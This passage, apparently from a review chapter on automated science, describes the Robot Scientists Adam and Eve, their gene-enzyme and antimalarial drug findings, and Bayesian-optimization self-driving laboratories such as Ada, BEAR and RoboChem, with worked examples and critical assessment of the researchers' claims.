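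King's group also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. The best of them needed about as many rounds as the robot to reach a given accuracy, as quoted in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009). The trial was small, and the task had a fixed list of possible answers, which favours a machine that can work through the whole list.

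For three of the eight genes, the system narrowed the candidates to a single enzyme. For the other five, two to four candidates remained because the metabolites needed to separate them weren't available. The hardware's readings of growth or no growth had about 25% noise, mostly from contamination, and technicians still moved plates in and out of the incubators. In a 2026 Robohub interview, *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science*, King says that the 2004 work automated the separate steps of the scientific method but not the whole cycle, and that the system did no novel science.

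### Why logic alone did not scale

Adam needed a model of everything already known about yeast metabolism to find something new. The 2004 model had about ten reactions, while Adam's covered roughly 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites. The group's *Supporting Online Material* for the 2009 study explains that purely logical abduction was too inefficient for a model this large. In principle any gene might encode any enzyme, and logic alone gives no reason to try one pairing before another.

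The replacement was a bioinformatic method that compared gene sequences to find likely pairings of genes and reactions. The software first listed the reactions with no known gene and kept those whose loss should interfere with growth. It then looked for genes in other organisms that encode the same class of enzyme, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Similar sequences suggest a common ancestor, and descendants of one gene often keep its function. King's group still calls this abduction, because shared ancestry would explain the similarity but is not certain.

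The database held one gene, from the brown rat, for 2-aminoadipate transaminase, an enzyme that helps fungi make the amino acid lysine. Three yeast genes (YER152C, YJL060W and YGL202W) resembled it, so Adam formed three hypotheses. The software then looked for metabolites within two reactions of the enzyme and found three that the laboratory had in stock, including lysine.

This made the search manageable by excluding most possible answers. The software had nothing to compare when no gene for an enzyme was known in any organism. It also could not find a yeast gene that had evolved the same function independently, with an unrelated sequence.

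For this part of the work, the *Supporting Online Material* describes only a search for nearby metabolites in stock, with no cost calculation. Adam demonstrated repeated cycles in a separate run of the 2004 task, where it did slightly better than the original system.

### Twenty hypotheses about thirteen enzymes

King's group reported the main results in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Adam tested 20 hypotheses about which genes encode 13 orphan enzymes. It made 6,657,024 measurements of yeast biomass, which formed 26,495 growth curves. The group then searched the literature on all 20 genes by hand.

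| Outcome | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| New, with statistically significant support (*P* < 0.05) | 12 |
| Already well supported in the literature | 6 |
| New, but with weak support (*P* = 0.13) | 1 |
| Probably wrong | 1 |

The six known pairings were on the list because Adam's database was incomplete. They are a useful check on the method because Adam found answers that people had reached independently, although its own evidence for one of the six was weak. King's later Scientific American article, *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, lists seven known pairings and describes all 20 hypotheses as experimentally confirmed, which is more favorable than the original results.

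With 20 tests, a threshold of 0.05 would produce one false positive on average if no hypothesis were true. Eight of the 12 new findings have *P* values of 0.0005 or less and would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The growth data alone give weaker support for the other four.

The group also checked the hypotheses about 2-aminoadipate transaminase by hand. They purified the proteins encoded by the three genes and mixed each with the enzyme's starting materials, and the reaction took place with all three. They then built strains lacking two of the genes at a time, and the strains' growth fitted Adam's conclusions.

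These are good experiments, but they cover only three of the 20 hypotheses, and a public database already listed the right function for one of the three genes, YGL202W. That leaves two of the 12 new findings with direct biochemical confirmation. Both were among the four less secure findings, which counts in Adam's favour. But the abstract's statement that manual experiments "confirmed Adam's conclusions" suggests a broader check than the group carried out. Two years later, King wrote in Scientific American that nobody had reported a mistake and that, to King's knowledge, no outside scientists had tried to reproduce the results.

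### A record of every well

Adam's records were unusually complete because a robot needs definite settings to run and can log them all. A human biologist might write "incubate with shaking overnight" without giving the speed or the number of hours. King's group designed a formal vocabulary called LABORS to describe Adam's experiments, and used it to write the whole investigation in Datalog, a logical language related to Prolog.

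The resulting record is a 366-megabyte tree, ten levels deep, with more than 10,000 units of research. One path runs from the overall investigation to the study of 2-aminoadipate transaminase, then to the gene YER152C, to a trial with lysine, and to a single well with 298 growth readings. A reader can trace a conclusion back to the measurements behind it. The group described its paper as merely the human-friendly summary of this record.

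The group used the data to examine a question that they, not Adam, had chosen. They compared the maximum growth rates of the deletion strains with that of the wild type, and found that a few mutants grew much more slowly but most grew slightly faster. They concluded that this casts doubt on the common assumption that evolution has tuned wild-type yeast to grow as fast as possible.

### Was Adam the first machine to make a discovery?

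The press release, *Robot scientist becomes first machine to discover new scientific knowledge* (2009), reported that the researchers believed Adam was the first machine to have "independently discovered new scientific knowledge". This claim is hard to defend if taken broadly. King and colleagues had themselves written in 2005 that several computer programs had already made explicit contributions to scientific knowledge, and the electrochemistry program FAHRENHEIT was running its own experiments in 1990. Bruce Buchanan, who worked on DENDRAL, a 1960s program that inferred molecular structures from chemical data, told Ghose in *Robo-researcher* that pieces of the puzzle had been in place for some years.

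King now claims more narrowly that Adam was the first machine to discover new knowledge by repeatedly forming hypotheses and testing them in physical experiments. This is much more plausible, because the earlier discovery programs mostly analysed data that people gave them, and the simplex laboratories ran experiments without hypotheses.

Adam also did not work entirely independently. It could run for a few days without help, but the group advised keeping a technician nearby. King admitted in Scientific American that the hardware and software often broke down, and that the software modules still needed some human involvement to work together. Before Adam generated any hypotheses, people had also corrected the metabolic map where they noticed conflicts with the public database. But people did not choose the individual gene-enzyme pairs or decide what each result meant for those pairs.

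Some critics doubted that Adam had discovered anything. Yong (2009), in *Enter Adam, the Robot Scientist*, observed that the answers were effectively hidden in the information people had programmed into it. Ada Lovelace made an earlier version of this objection in the nineteenth century, when she said that Charles Babbage's planned computer could only do what people knew how to order it to do. King, Schuler Costa and colleagues, in *Automating Science*, accept that the objection "has real teeth", because Adam was very far from seeking out its own scientific problems. But they reply that Adam learned from observing the physical world, so its conclusions did not simply follow from its programming.

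The reply is right about part of the process. Adam's databases already contained the list of candidates, in the sense that anyone with the same software could have produced it. But identifying the correct candidates required growth curves, which were not in the databases. The new knowledge came from the experiments, and people had supplied the method for choosing what to test.

The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams raised a larger objection in a letter to *Science* in June 2009. They called King's group "seriously mistaken about the nature of the scientific enterprise". They allowed that machines might contribute to normal science, which works within accepted ideas, but saw no mechanism by which a machine could overturn those ideas. They also thought normal science added little to knowledge. *Make way for robot scientists*, the reply by Byrne, Liakata and colleagues (2009), objected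 that this dismissed the vast bulk of science. It agreed that nobody could yet automate revolutionary science, but argued that scientific ability forms a continuum, as chess ability does, and that computers had improved at chess step by step until they reached the level of world champions.

Byrne and colleagues are right about normal science, and linking a dozen genes to seven orphan enzymes is respectable normal science. Their comparison with chess is weaker, because a better chess program still uses the same board and pieces, while a scientific revolution often changes the basic concepts scientists work with.

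King's group called the new knowledge from Adam modest but not trivial, though the 2-aminoadipate result may settle a 50-year-old puzzle. Adam was expensive, and King conceded that the money would probably have gone further on human biologists, according to Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*.

### The hypothesis Adam could not form

The probable mistake among the 20 hypotheses shows a limit of Adam's reasoning. Adam proposed that the gene YIL033C encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The software identified 11 metabolites that should affect a mutant without this enzyme differently from the wild type. All 11 did, with a *P* value below 0.0001, among the strongest results in the study.

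According to the literature, YIL033C encodes part of a protein that controls the activity of other enzymes. Removing a regulator can disturb many reactions at once, which may instead be enough to explain all 11 effects. The group left open the possibility that the gene could do both jobs. The statistical test had shown that the mutant responded differently to these metabolites, but it could not identify the cause.

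Adam could not generate a hypothesis about the regulator, because its map contained metabolites, reactions, enzymes and genes but no control mechanisms, and its hypotheses all had the form "this gene encodes this enzyme". More experiments of the same kind would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion. A simplex search has a similar problem when it can't distinguish a fouled reactor from poor conditions, but it doesn't explain its results, whereas Adam produced an explanation that looked well supported.

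Sparkes and colleagues expected a better model and broader background knowledge to eventually remove this kind of error. Adding regulation to the map would have let Adam compare the two explanations. But a person would have had to notice the gap, as King's group did when they found the rival explanation in the literature, and then write the new kind of statement into the program. Building a machine that can change its own representational language and invent concepts its designers did not specify is still an unresolved challenge, according to King's 2026 survey.

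## Eve: choosing which drug candidates to test

In 2009, King's group installed its next robot, Eve, beside Adam. Eve searched a collection of chemical compounds for ones that might lead to new drugs. Its software produced a formula that predicts a compound's effect from its structure. Unlike Adam's hypotheses, which were either true or false, the formula only had to be good at picking compounds and did not have to explain anything.

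*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland et al., 2015) describes the usual first steps of drug discovery. Researchers develop an assay, a cheap test that indicates whether a compound might treat a disease, and run it on every compound in a library of thousands or even millions. Compounds that pass are called hits. Many hits are false, so the researchers retest them more carefully. They then fit a quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR), a function that predicts a compound's activity from its structure, and use it to decide which compounds to make and test next. They repeat this cycle until they have a lead, a compound promising enough to develop further. Drug companies had put much of their effort into automating the library screen, and less into the later steps.

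### Three yeasts in one well

Much of Eve's work concerned malaria and the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), which cells need to make DNA. The malaria drug pyrimethamine blocks the parasite's DHFR, but some parasites have evolved resistance. People also have DHFR, so a new drug has to block the parasite's enzyme without blocking the human one.

Yeast also depends on DHFR, and King's group used this to build the assay. In one strain they replaced the yeast's DHFR gene with the gene from *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria. A second strain received the gene from drug-resistant *P. vivax*, and a third the human gene. Each strain also made a fluorescent protein of a different colour, so all three could compete in the same well. Eve measured the fluorescence every 90 minutes to see which strains were falling behind. The group was looking for compounds that satisfy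 a logical formula:

(blocks *P. vivax* DHFR) AND (blocks resistant *P. vivax* DHFR) AND NOT (blocks human DHFR).

The human-gene strain also helps detect general toxicity, because a compound that simply poisons yeast will slow all three strains. However, this test can miss compounds that harm human cells without affecting yeast.

This design is particularly useful for *P. vivax*, which researchers cannot grow continuously in the laboratory. Each new assay took only about one person-month and $15,000. The group also built assays for enzymes from the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, Chagas disease, leishmaniasis and schistosomiasis.

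### From screening to selecting

Eve worked in three stages. The first was an ordinary screen of a random part of the library, with one compound in each well. In the group's trial, Eve screened 4,800 of the 14,400 compounds this way. In the original design, which Sparkes and colleagues described in 2010, Eve would instead monitor the results as they came in and stop the screen automatically once it had enough hits.

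In the second stage, Eve retested the hits at six concentrations (one of them zero), with eight repeats of each. That takes 48 wells per compound, so a 384-well plate holds only eight compounds.

In the third stage, the software fitted a QSAR and used it to choose among the untested compounds. It described each compound by a list of ones and zeros that recorded which short chains of linked atoms the molecule contains. The predicted activity was a weighted sum,

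*T̄*(*x*) = Σ *wⱼxⱼ*,

where *xⱼ* is 1 if the compound contains chain *j* and 0 if it does not. The method, ridge regression, finds weights that fit the results so far while keeping them small. It can also estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, *σ*(*x*), which is large for compounds with chains that few tested compounds share. Eve picked the compounds with the highest

*T̄*(*x*) + *b* · *σ*(*x*),

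where *b* sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose *b* is 1, compound A has a predicted activity of 70 with an uncertainty of 5, and compound B has 60 with an uncertainty of 20. The scores are 75 and 80, so Eve tests B, which could turn out much better than predicted and will in any case improve the model more. With *b* at 0, Eve would test A.

Computer scientists call this active learning, because the program chooses the data it learns from. It is also a form of Bayesian optimization, applied to a list of molecules instead of a range of temperatures. De Grave, Ramon and De Raedt developed the method in *Active Learning for High Throughput Screening* (2008) to find the *k* best items on a list, since a drug project needs several different leads and not just the best compound.

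The group ran this loop with real experiments for three rounds of 96 compounds each. The article doesn't report how many hits these rounds found. At 48 wells per compound, the three rounds would have used 13,824 wells. A quick screen of the remaining 9,600 compounds would have used 9,600 wells, plus more to confirm its hits. Testing a few compounds carefully therefore doesn't necessarily use fewer wells than testing all of them quickly.

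People also had to start some of the programs between stages. These steps were routine, and the group could have automated them but did not, so King's 2026 survey somewhat overstates Eve's automation by listing it as "full".

### What a missed hit costs

Williams and colleagues needed thousands of learning cycles to compare selective testing with a full screen, far more than they could run physically, so they simulated them. Eve had already tested all 14,400 compounds in a full screen, so whenever the selection program chose a compound, the group looked up the recorded result.

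They then calculated how much better or worse off a laboratory would be with selective testing. In the cost model of Williams and colleagues, the difference is

Δ*U* = *Nₑ*(*Tₘ* + *Cₘ* − *T*꜀ − *C*꜀) + *Nₓ*(*T*꜀ + *C*꜀ − *Uₕ*) + *Nₘ*(*Tₘ* + *Cₘ*).

*T* is the cost of the time to test one compound, and *C* is the cost of the compound used up. Their subscript is *m* for a quick mass-screening test and *c* for a careful, targeted one. *Nₑ* is the number of compounds Eve selects and tests, *Nₘ* the number it leaves untested, and *Nₓ* the number of hits among those it leaves. *Uₕ* is the value of a hit. The first term is the extra cost of testing carefully. The middle term is the value lost on missed hits, less the cost saved by not confirming them. The last term is the saving on compounds Eve never tests.

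In an invented example, a quick test costs 1 unit in total and a careful one costs 20. Eve tests 300 compounds, leaves 9,300 untested and misses 20 hits. If a hit is worth *Uₕ* units, the net gain from selective testing over testing every compound is 300 × (−19) + 20 × (20 − *Uₕ*) + 9,300, or 4,000 − 20*Uₕ*. Selective testing is therefore better only if a hit is worth less than 200 quick tests.

In the simulation for *P. vivax* DHFR, the cheapest policy was to screen between a third and a half of the library, or 4,800 to 7,200 compounds. The group varied the costs and found that selective testing was the better choice under most conditions. Its advantage was greatest when compounds were expensive and cycles were fast. The advantage should also grow in proportion to the size of the library, if hits are equally common in large and small libraries.

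The main weakness is that Williams and colleagues compared Eve with a screen that tests the library in random order. They acknowledge that other orderings might also beat random order, such as testing chemically diverse compounds first or ranking compounds by computer simulation. The result therefore supports using some method of selection, but doesn't establish that Eve's was particularly good. In Scientific American's *Robot Scientist Discovers Potential Malaria Drug*, Sean Ekins, a drug-discovery consultant, said Eve should compete directly with a computational chemist. King wanted such a contest too, but said it was hard to organize.

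### TNP-470 and triclosan

Eve's best-known findings came from screening a library of about 1,600 existing drugs for new uses. The group considered this library too small for selective testing, so Eve tested every compound, without using its learning loop or selection rule, and then confirmed the hits. Its assays were responsible for much of what it found.

One hit was TNP-470, which other researchers had investigated as a cancer drug because it stops the growth of new blood vessels. Laboratory tests on the purified enzymes supported the result. A concentration of 0.16 µM halved the activity of *P. vivax* DHFR, while halving the activity of the human enzyme took more than 165 µM, about a thousand times as much. Earlier studies had found that TNP-470 acts against malaria parasites, including in mice, through a different enzyme called MetAP2. Eve's screening identified DHFR as a second target.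 Ekins was unimpressed, since drug companies knew of hundreds of more potent antimalarial compounds. King told Scientific American that the group had expected only to demonstrate the AI, not to find anything useful.

TNP-470 has not become a malaria drug. Williams and colleagues describe it as an approved compound, and an OECD report describes the drugs Eve found as known to be safe, but both descriptions seem to conflict with later reports. According to *A Phase 1 Safety Study of Evexomostat (SDX-7320)*, no drug that works by blocking MetAP2 has been approved, because of toxicity and poor drug properties. *Discovery and Preclinical Development of Antigiardiasis Fumagillol Derivatives* reports that beloranib, an obesity treatment chemically related to TNP-470, failed in late-stage trials after two patients died, and that the US Food and Drug Administration halted trials of a successor over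 concerns about the heart and circulation.

The evidence for triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient of some toothpastes, is more thorough. Researchers had known since 2001 that it stops the deadliest malaria parasite, *P. falciparum*, from growing in culture, and they assumed it worked by blocking the enzyme enoyl reductase. Later work showed that the parasite doesn't need that enzyme while it lives in red blood cells, which left the effect unexplained. Bilsland, van Vliet and colleagues (2018), in *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target for the antimalarial action*, report that Eve's screen identified triclosan as a DHFR inhibitor, and that triclosan also worked on yeast with the drug-resistant enzymes.

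People then ran the follow-up experiments. Purified *P. vivax* DHFR was more than 20 times as sensitive to triclosan as the human enzyme. In the most convincing test, Bilsland and colleagues gave living *P. falciparum* parasites the human DHFR gene. They reasoned that if triclosan kills by blocking the parasite's DHFR, a spare enzyme that is less sensitive to the drug should protect the parasite. The altered parasites did tolerate triclosan better. The evidence that triclosan also blocks drug-resistant forms of the parasite enzyme is weaker. The group could not purify a stable resistant enzyme, so this evidence comes only from the yeast assays and a computer simulation of how the molecules fit together.

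Triclosan has not become a malaria drug either. Bilsland and colleagues acknowledged that experiments in infected mice had given contradictory results and that getting enough of the drug into the body might be difficult. Some later drug design has stayed with the older target, enoyl reductase. *Structure-Based Design and Pharmacophore-Based Virtual Screening of Combinatorial Library of Triclosan Analogues* looks for triclosan variants that block it. The newest proposal is to treat the mosquito instead of the patient. In *Contact-mediated triclosan delivery for transmission blocking of Plasmodium in Anopheles stephensi*, Jeena, Kumar and colleagues (2026) kept mosquitoes for an hour in glass bottles coated with triclosan, then fed them blood containing a rodent malaria parasite. This cut the number of parasite cysts in the mosquitoes' guts by up to 86%. The work is still at the laboratory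 stage and doesn't depend on Eve's finding about DHFR.

### King's two lineages

King's 2026 survey divides the history of automated science into two lines. Adam is the main ancestor of "AI scientists", systems that form explicit hypotheses and revise their beliefs. Eve is the main ancestor of self-driving laboratories, which search a space of experiments efficiently without needing a hypothesis. King writes that Eve "led directly" to the modern field and established its basic cycle of prediction, selection, execution, measurement and learning.

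The distinction between the two kinds of work is useful, but the claim about Eve's place in history is doubtful. King's account goes from Żytkow's electrochemistry in 1990 to Adam and Eve, omitting self-optimizing reactors, which date from the 1970s. By 2007, Krishnadasan and colleagues' nanoparticle reactor ran nearly all of King's cycle, two years before Eve existed and eight years before Eve's results appeared. McMullen's reactor does not fit neatly into either kind of work because it both optimized yields and tested rival rate laws.

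Unlike these reactors, which searched over a few numerical settings, Eve could choose among thousands of separate molecules by learning from their structures. That makes it an important early self-driving laboratory, and perhaps the ancestor of those that search for drugs. To show that it was the ancestor of the whole field, King would need evidence that the later chemistry and materials laboratories based their designs on Eve rather than the reactors, but the survey says only that those laboratories applied related principles.

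### A fixed library, assay and target

Eve could test only the 14,400 compounds in its library, which the supplier had chosen by filtering a larger collection for drug-like properties and then for variety. Sparkes and colleagues had hoped that Eve would go on to recommend compounds to buy, and perhaps new ones to make, but in 2015 it still chose only from the library and had no equipment for chemical synthesis. Graff, Shakhnovich and Coley (2021), in *Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning*, apply the same approach to much larger virtual libraries, with a computer simulation in place of the physical assay.

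Eve also could not change its assay. People engineered the yeast strains and defined the quantity that the model had to predict, and Williams and colleagues state that this was the only intellectual work people did. It was a large share of the thinking, since it determined what would count as a good compound. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, worried in Scientific American that people would take Eve's results at face value and never examine how it produced them.

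Eve also could not choose its target, and this could make it miss drugs such as TNP-470. A conference poster by Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, *Eve* (2015), shows that TNP-470 slowed the yeast with *P. vivax* DHFR but not the yeast with *P. falciparum* DHFR. In a search for drugs against *P. falciparum*, Eve would therefore have rejected TNP-470, although the drug stops that parasite from growing in culture. Eve could not have discovered the error, because its wells contained only yeast.

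## Laboratories run by Bayesian optimization

Eve chose compounds using a prediction plus a bonus for uncertainty. This was an early use of Bayesian optimization, which became standard in self-driving laboratories from the late 2010s. It was still the exception when Gongora, Xu and colleagues built a laboratory around it to test 3D-printed parts (*A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*, 2020). *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the laboratories that had measured their own performance and found that almost all of them used it.

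Bayesian optimization suits laboratories because an experiment takes far more time and money than a calculation. The software can therefore spend time refitting its model to all of the campaign's results before choosing each experiment, whereas a simplex search uses only a few results at a time.

### Gaussian processes

The surrogate model is a fast statistical model that predicts the results of experiments not yet run. In most laboratories it is a Gaussian process. For any experiment *x*, a Gaussian process gives a bell curve of possible results. The curve's mean, *μ*(*x*), is the prediction, and its standard deviation, *s*(*x*), measures the uncertainty.

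The model assumes that similar experiments give similar results, and a formula called the kernel defines "similar". Gongora and colleagues used a common one:

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *α*² exp(−½ Σ (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*)² / *βᵢ*²).

Here *α* sets how widely results vary overall. Each *βᵢ* is a length scale, which sets how far variable *i* must change before one result says little about another. After a single measurement *y*₁ at *x*₁, the predictions are

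*μ*(*x*) = *m* + (*y*₁ − *m*) · *k*(*x*, *x*₁) / (*α*² + *σ*²),

*s*²(*x*) = *α*² − *k*(*x*, *x*₁)² / (*α*² + *σ*²),

where *m* is the average result expected beforehand and *σ* is the standard deviation of the measurement error. With more measurements, matrices replace the single numbers, but the idea is the same.

Suppose the chemist with the heated tube expects yields of around 50%, give or take 15 points, and sets a length scale of 10 °C and a measurement error of 3 points. The first experiment, at 70 °C, gives 64%. The model then predicts:

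| Temperature | Predicted yield | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 63.5% | 2.9 |
| 80 °C | 58.2% | 12.1 |
| 100 °C | 50.1% | 15.0 |

The model's prediction at 70 °C nearly matches the measurement, while its prediction at 100 °C is almost unaffected by the data. Far from the data, this Gaussian process returns to its starting average with a large uncertainty, whereas the plane-fitting rule kept extending a slope.

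The length scales matter a lot but are not known in advance. Gongora and colleagues started each one at a tenth of its variable's range and had the software re-estimate them after every result. They also kept the estimates within a factor of ten of the starting values, because a handful of data points can produce absurd estimates.

### Expected improvement

An acquisition function turns the prediction and its uncertainty into a score for each candidate. One of the most popular is expected improvement, the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far, counting any result that fails to beat it as zero. If the best result is *y*ₘₐₓ, then

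EI(*x*) = (*μ* − *y*ₘₐₓ) · Φ(*z*) + *s* · φ(*z*), with *z* = (*μ* − *y*ₘₐₓ) / *s*.

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z*. Suppose the best yield so far is 64% and the system has two candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield | 60% | 65% |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of beating 64% | 34% | 69% |
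| Average gain if it does | 6.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Expected improvement | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |

The system runs A, although A's predicted yield is lower than one the chemist has already obtained. B is twice as likely to improve on that yield, but the improvement would probably be small. Eve's rule would also pick A if *b* were 1 (70 against 67), but would pick B if *b* were 0.5 (66 against 65).

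A good choice depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. With a standard deviation of 7 instead of 10, A's score would drop to 1.2 and the system would run B. A model that underestimates its uncertainty therefore stops exploring too early, even if its predictions are reasonable.

### Ada and the thin films

Ada, a robot at the University of British Columbia, makes and tests thin films. MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2019), in *Self-driving laboratory for accelerated discovery of thin-film materials*, used it on spiro-OMeTAD, a material that carries positive charges out of some experimental solar cells. The robot mixed an ink, spun it onto a glass slide, heated the film, photographed it, and measured its conductivity and the light it absorbed. Each film took about 20 minutes.

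The group wanted to raise charge mobility, which is how easily charges move through the film. A valid measurement usually requires building a device with several layers, which would have been much too slow. They therefore divided the film's conductance, which depends on both the number of charges and their mobility, by its absorption of light, which indicates the number of charges. The result, which they called "pseudomobility", doesn't depend on the film's thickness, so the loop could not raise its score just by making thicker films.

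The system varied the heating time and the proportion of a cobalt dopant, an additive that creates the charges. It ran two separate campaigns of 35 films, each of which took less than 30 hours and had one failed film. Both campaigns ended at about 0.4 units of dopant per unit of spiro-OMeTAD and 75 seconds of heating, and they reached the same maximum pseudomobility.

Early experiments in the second campaign clustered around a lower peak, with equal amounts of dopant and spiro-OMeTAD and more than 200 seconds of heating. A simplex search that started there could easily have stayed at that peak. Ada's software, Phoenics, alternates between favouring exploration and favouring conditions it predicts will perform well, and it went on to find the higher peak.

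MacLeod and colleagues give the design too much credit when they call the lower peak an "unexpected scientific observation from an artificially intelligent experimental design". The algorithm received only one number per film, so it could not investigate why a second peak existed. People later examined the photographs and found that films with intermediate amounts of dopant had broken up during heating, while heavily doped films had stayed intact. They then proposed an explanation based on the dopant's melting point. Ada contributed by testing films outside the usual range, but people had also set the range it searched.

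### BEAR and the crossed barrels

Gongora and colleagues called their laboratory BEAR, for Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher. Five 3D printers made small plastic "crossed barrels", each with two round platforms joined by twisted hollow columns. A robot arm carried each barrel to a scale and then to a machine that crushed it. The objective was toughness, the energy a barrel absorbs before it fails, which is hard to simulate because the columns buckle and press against each other. The four variables were the number of columns and their twist, radius and wall thickness.

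The group first printed one design 240 times, and the toughness had a standard deviation of 12.8% of the mean. They then tested each of 600 designs on a grid three times, for a total of 1,800 tests. They fitted a Gaussian process to the grid results and used it as a simulated laboratory to compare decision rules over hundreds of campaigns. When they added realistic noise, expected improvement was the only rule whose typical campaign got above 90% of the best possible toughness within 100 experiments. Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a fixed number of points evenly over the space, reached 75%.

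In the physical laboratory, BEAR ran six campaigns of 100 experiments. Three used expected improvement, and three used maximum variance, a rule that always selects the design whose predicted result is most uncertain. The group printed ten copies of each campaign's predicted best design. Five of the six designs, including all three from expected improvement, were tougher than the best design predicted from the grid. These comparisons are unusually convincing because they rest on new measurements of the final designs rather than on the highest single reading, which may be due to luck.

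The almost 60-fold saving reported in the abstract comes from one further campaign. After 12 hours and 32 experiments, its predicted best design was as tough as the best from the grid, which had taken 1,800 experiments, or 56 times as many. The saving in designs is only about 19-fold, because the grid tested each design three times. The system chose all 32 experiments by maximum variance, since the group had planned to switch to expected improvement only after 12 hours. The model and well-spread data had therefore matched the grid before the system began to target high scores. Gongora and colleagues also point out that showing 32 experiments were enough required more than 2,500.

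That campaign used all the printers at once, so the system had to choose new designs while others were still printing. If it took the highest scores, it would print several nearly identical barrels. A common remedy relies on the fact that the Gaussian process formula for *s*² does not contain the reading *y*₁, so the software can work out how much an experiment will reduce the uncertainty before the result comes in. Once candidate A is running, the software lowers the uncertainty around A, the scores of its neighbours fall too, and the next printer gets a different design. However, each choice uses less information than it would have if the laboratory had waited for the results.

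### Solvents, catalysts and molecules

A kernel requires a distance between experiments, but there is no obvious distance between solvents such as toluene and pyridine. The simplest solution is one-hot encoding, which gives each option its own variable, set to 1 if that option is chosen and 0 otherwise. Oh and colleagues warn that this adds many dimensions when the list of options is long. One-hot encoding also puts every pair of options the same distance apart, so a good result in toluene raises the predictions for water as much as those for xylene, which is chemically similar to toluene.

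Descriptors represent a molecule by numbers for chemical properties such as polarity or size, so that similar molecules sit near each other. *Sequential closed loop Bayesian optimization as a guide* uses descriptors of physical properties to pick promising light-absorbing catalysts from a virtual library of 560 molecules. Descriptors help only if they capture the properties that affect the result, and people usually have to guess which those are.

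RoboChem, which Aidan Slattery, Timothy Noël and colleagues built at the University of Amsterdam, searches over both kinds of variable in reactions driven by light. Pumps push the mixture through a tube lit by powerful LEDs and on to a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which identifies the products and measures the yield. *Automated self-optimization, intensification, and scale-up of photocatalysis in flow* (2024) reports results for 19 molecules. RoboChem optimized yield, throughput or a combination of the two, and found conditions that matched or beat those chemists had found by hand.

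RoboChem searched for separate conditions for each molecule, which may be the most useful part of the work. Chemists often tune a reaction on one molecule and apply the same conditions to the rest, so a poor yield may only mean that the conditions don't suit that molecule. According to AIhub's *RoboChem a platform for optimising photochemical processes* (2024), the group also isolated and checked all the products by hand. The isolated yields were close to the NMR readings, so the loop had not been optimizing an instrument error.

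The preprint *An all-in-one multipurpose robotic platform for the self-optimization, intensification and scale-up* (2023) reports up to 550 times as much product per unit of volume and time as in batch processes. The comparison is between a narrow, brightly lit tube and an ordinary vessel, so the reactor probably accounts for much of the gain. Pilon (2026) reports that a cheaper successor, RoboChem-Flex, handled six case studies, including enzymatic and heat-driven reactions.

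### Five laboratories looking for laser materials

Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and Han Hao led a search for organic laser materials that varied only the molecules, not temperatures or times. *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* (2023), the preprint of a 2024 *Science* article, describes five laboratories on different continents that shared one planner in the cloud. Robots assembled molecules from building blocks and measured their optical properties. The planner chose new molecules in batches without waiting for every laboratory to finish.

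The usual ways of describing molecules failed. Hao's slides report no obvious correlation between structure and laser performance, and most candidates performed poorly. The group therefore trained a neural network to predict six properties that they had calculated with quantum chemistry. During training, the network developed its own numerical description of each molecule, which the group used as the input for the Bayesian optimization. The code that Strieth-Kalthoff and Hao released with *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop (ACDC) Discovery of Organic Laser Materials* has separate parts for the calculations, the network and the optimizer. The optimizer is the most general of the three, but it depended on people first finding a good description of the molecules.

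The campaign found 21 new materials with state-of-the-art performance. The group then made one in gram quantities and confirmed that it emitted light in a thin-film device, an important check because the loop had tested molecules, not devices. The University of Toronto contrasts the two-month campaign with the previous few decades, which had produced only ten to 20 candidates. This comparison does not separate the planner's contribution from those of the robots and the five collaborating laboratories. Having the same robots test randomly chosen molecules would have been a better check on the planner.

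### Several objectives at once

Many materials have to meet more than one goal. In *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*, MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2022) used Ada to make palladium films. They wanted films that conducted well and formed at low temperatures, but improving one usually made the other worse. One approach is to combine the objectives into a single number with fixed weights, as McMullen did with yield and production rate. The result then depends on weights that were chosen before anyone knew what the trade-off looked like.

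The alternative is to map the Pareto front, the set of results that nobody can improve on one objective without doing worse on another. Suppose a flow reactor has reached a yield of 80% at 2 grams an hour and 60% at 5 grams an hour. On a graph of yield against output, the rectangles from the origin to these two points together cover an area of 80 × 2 + 60 × 3 = 340. A result of 70% at 4 grams an hour would add 20 to this area, while 90% at 1 gram an hour would add 10. The software can therefore score candidates by the expected increase in area, or in hypervolume when there are more than two objectives. A person still has to pick one point from the final front.

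### Constraints and failed runs

Some constraints are known beforehand. If four volumes must add up to 250 µL, for example, the software considers only mixtures that do. Other constraints become known only when an experiment fails, such as when a solid blocks a tube or a mixture sets before the robot can measure it. Chen and colleagues recommend treating such failures as data, because using them to predict where experiments will fail reduces the number of wasted experiments.

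One way to do this is to fit a second model that predicts the chance that an experiment will work, and multiply the expected improvement by that chance. If candidate A has a 50% chance of clogging the reactor and B a 5% chance, their scores become 1.2 and 1.3, and the system now runs B. Recording a failed experiment as a yield of zero is worse. McMullen's simplex worked with invented zeros because it used only the order of the results. A Gaussian process assumes that neighbouring conditions give similar yields, so a false zero next to an 80% yield lowers the predictions for good conditions nearby.

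Learning from failures is acceptable for clogged tubes but not for explosions, so people have to rule out dangerous experiments in advance.

### How many experiments it saves

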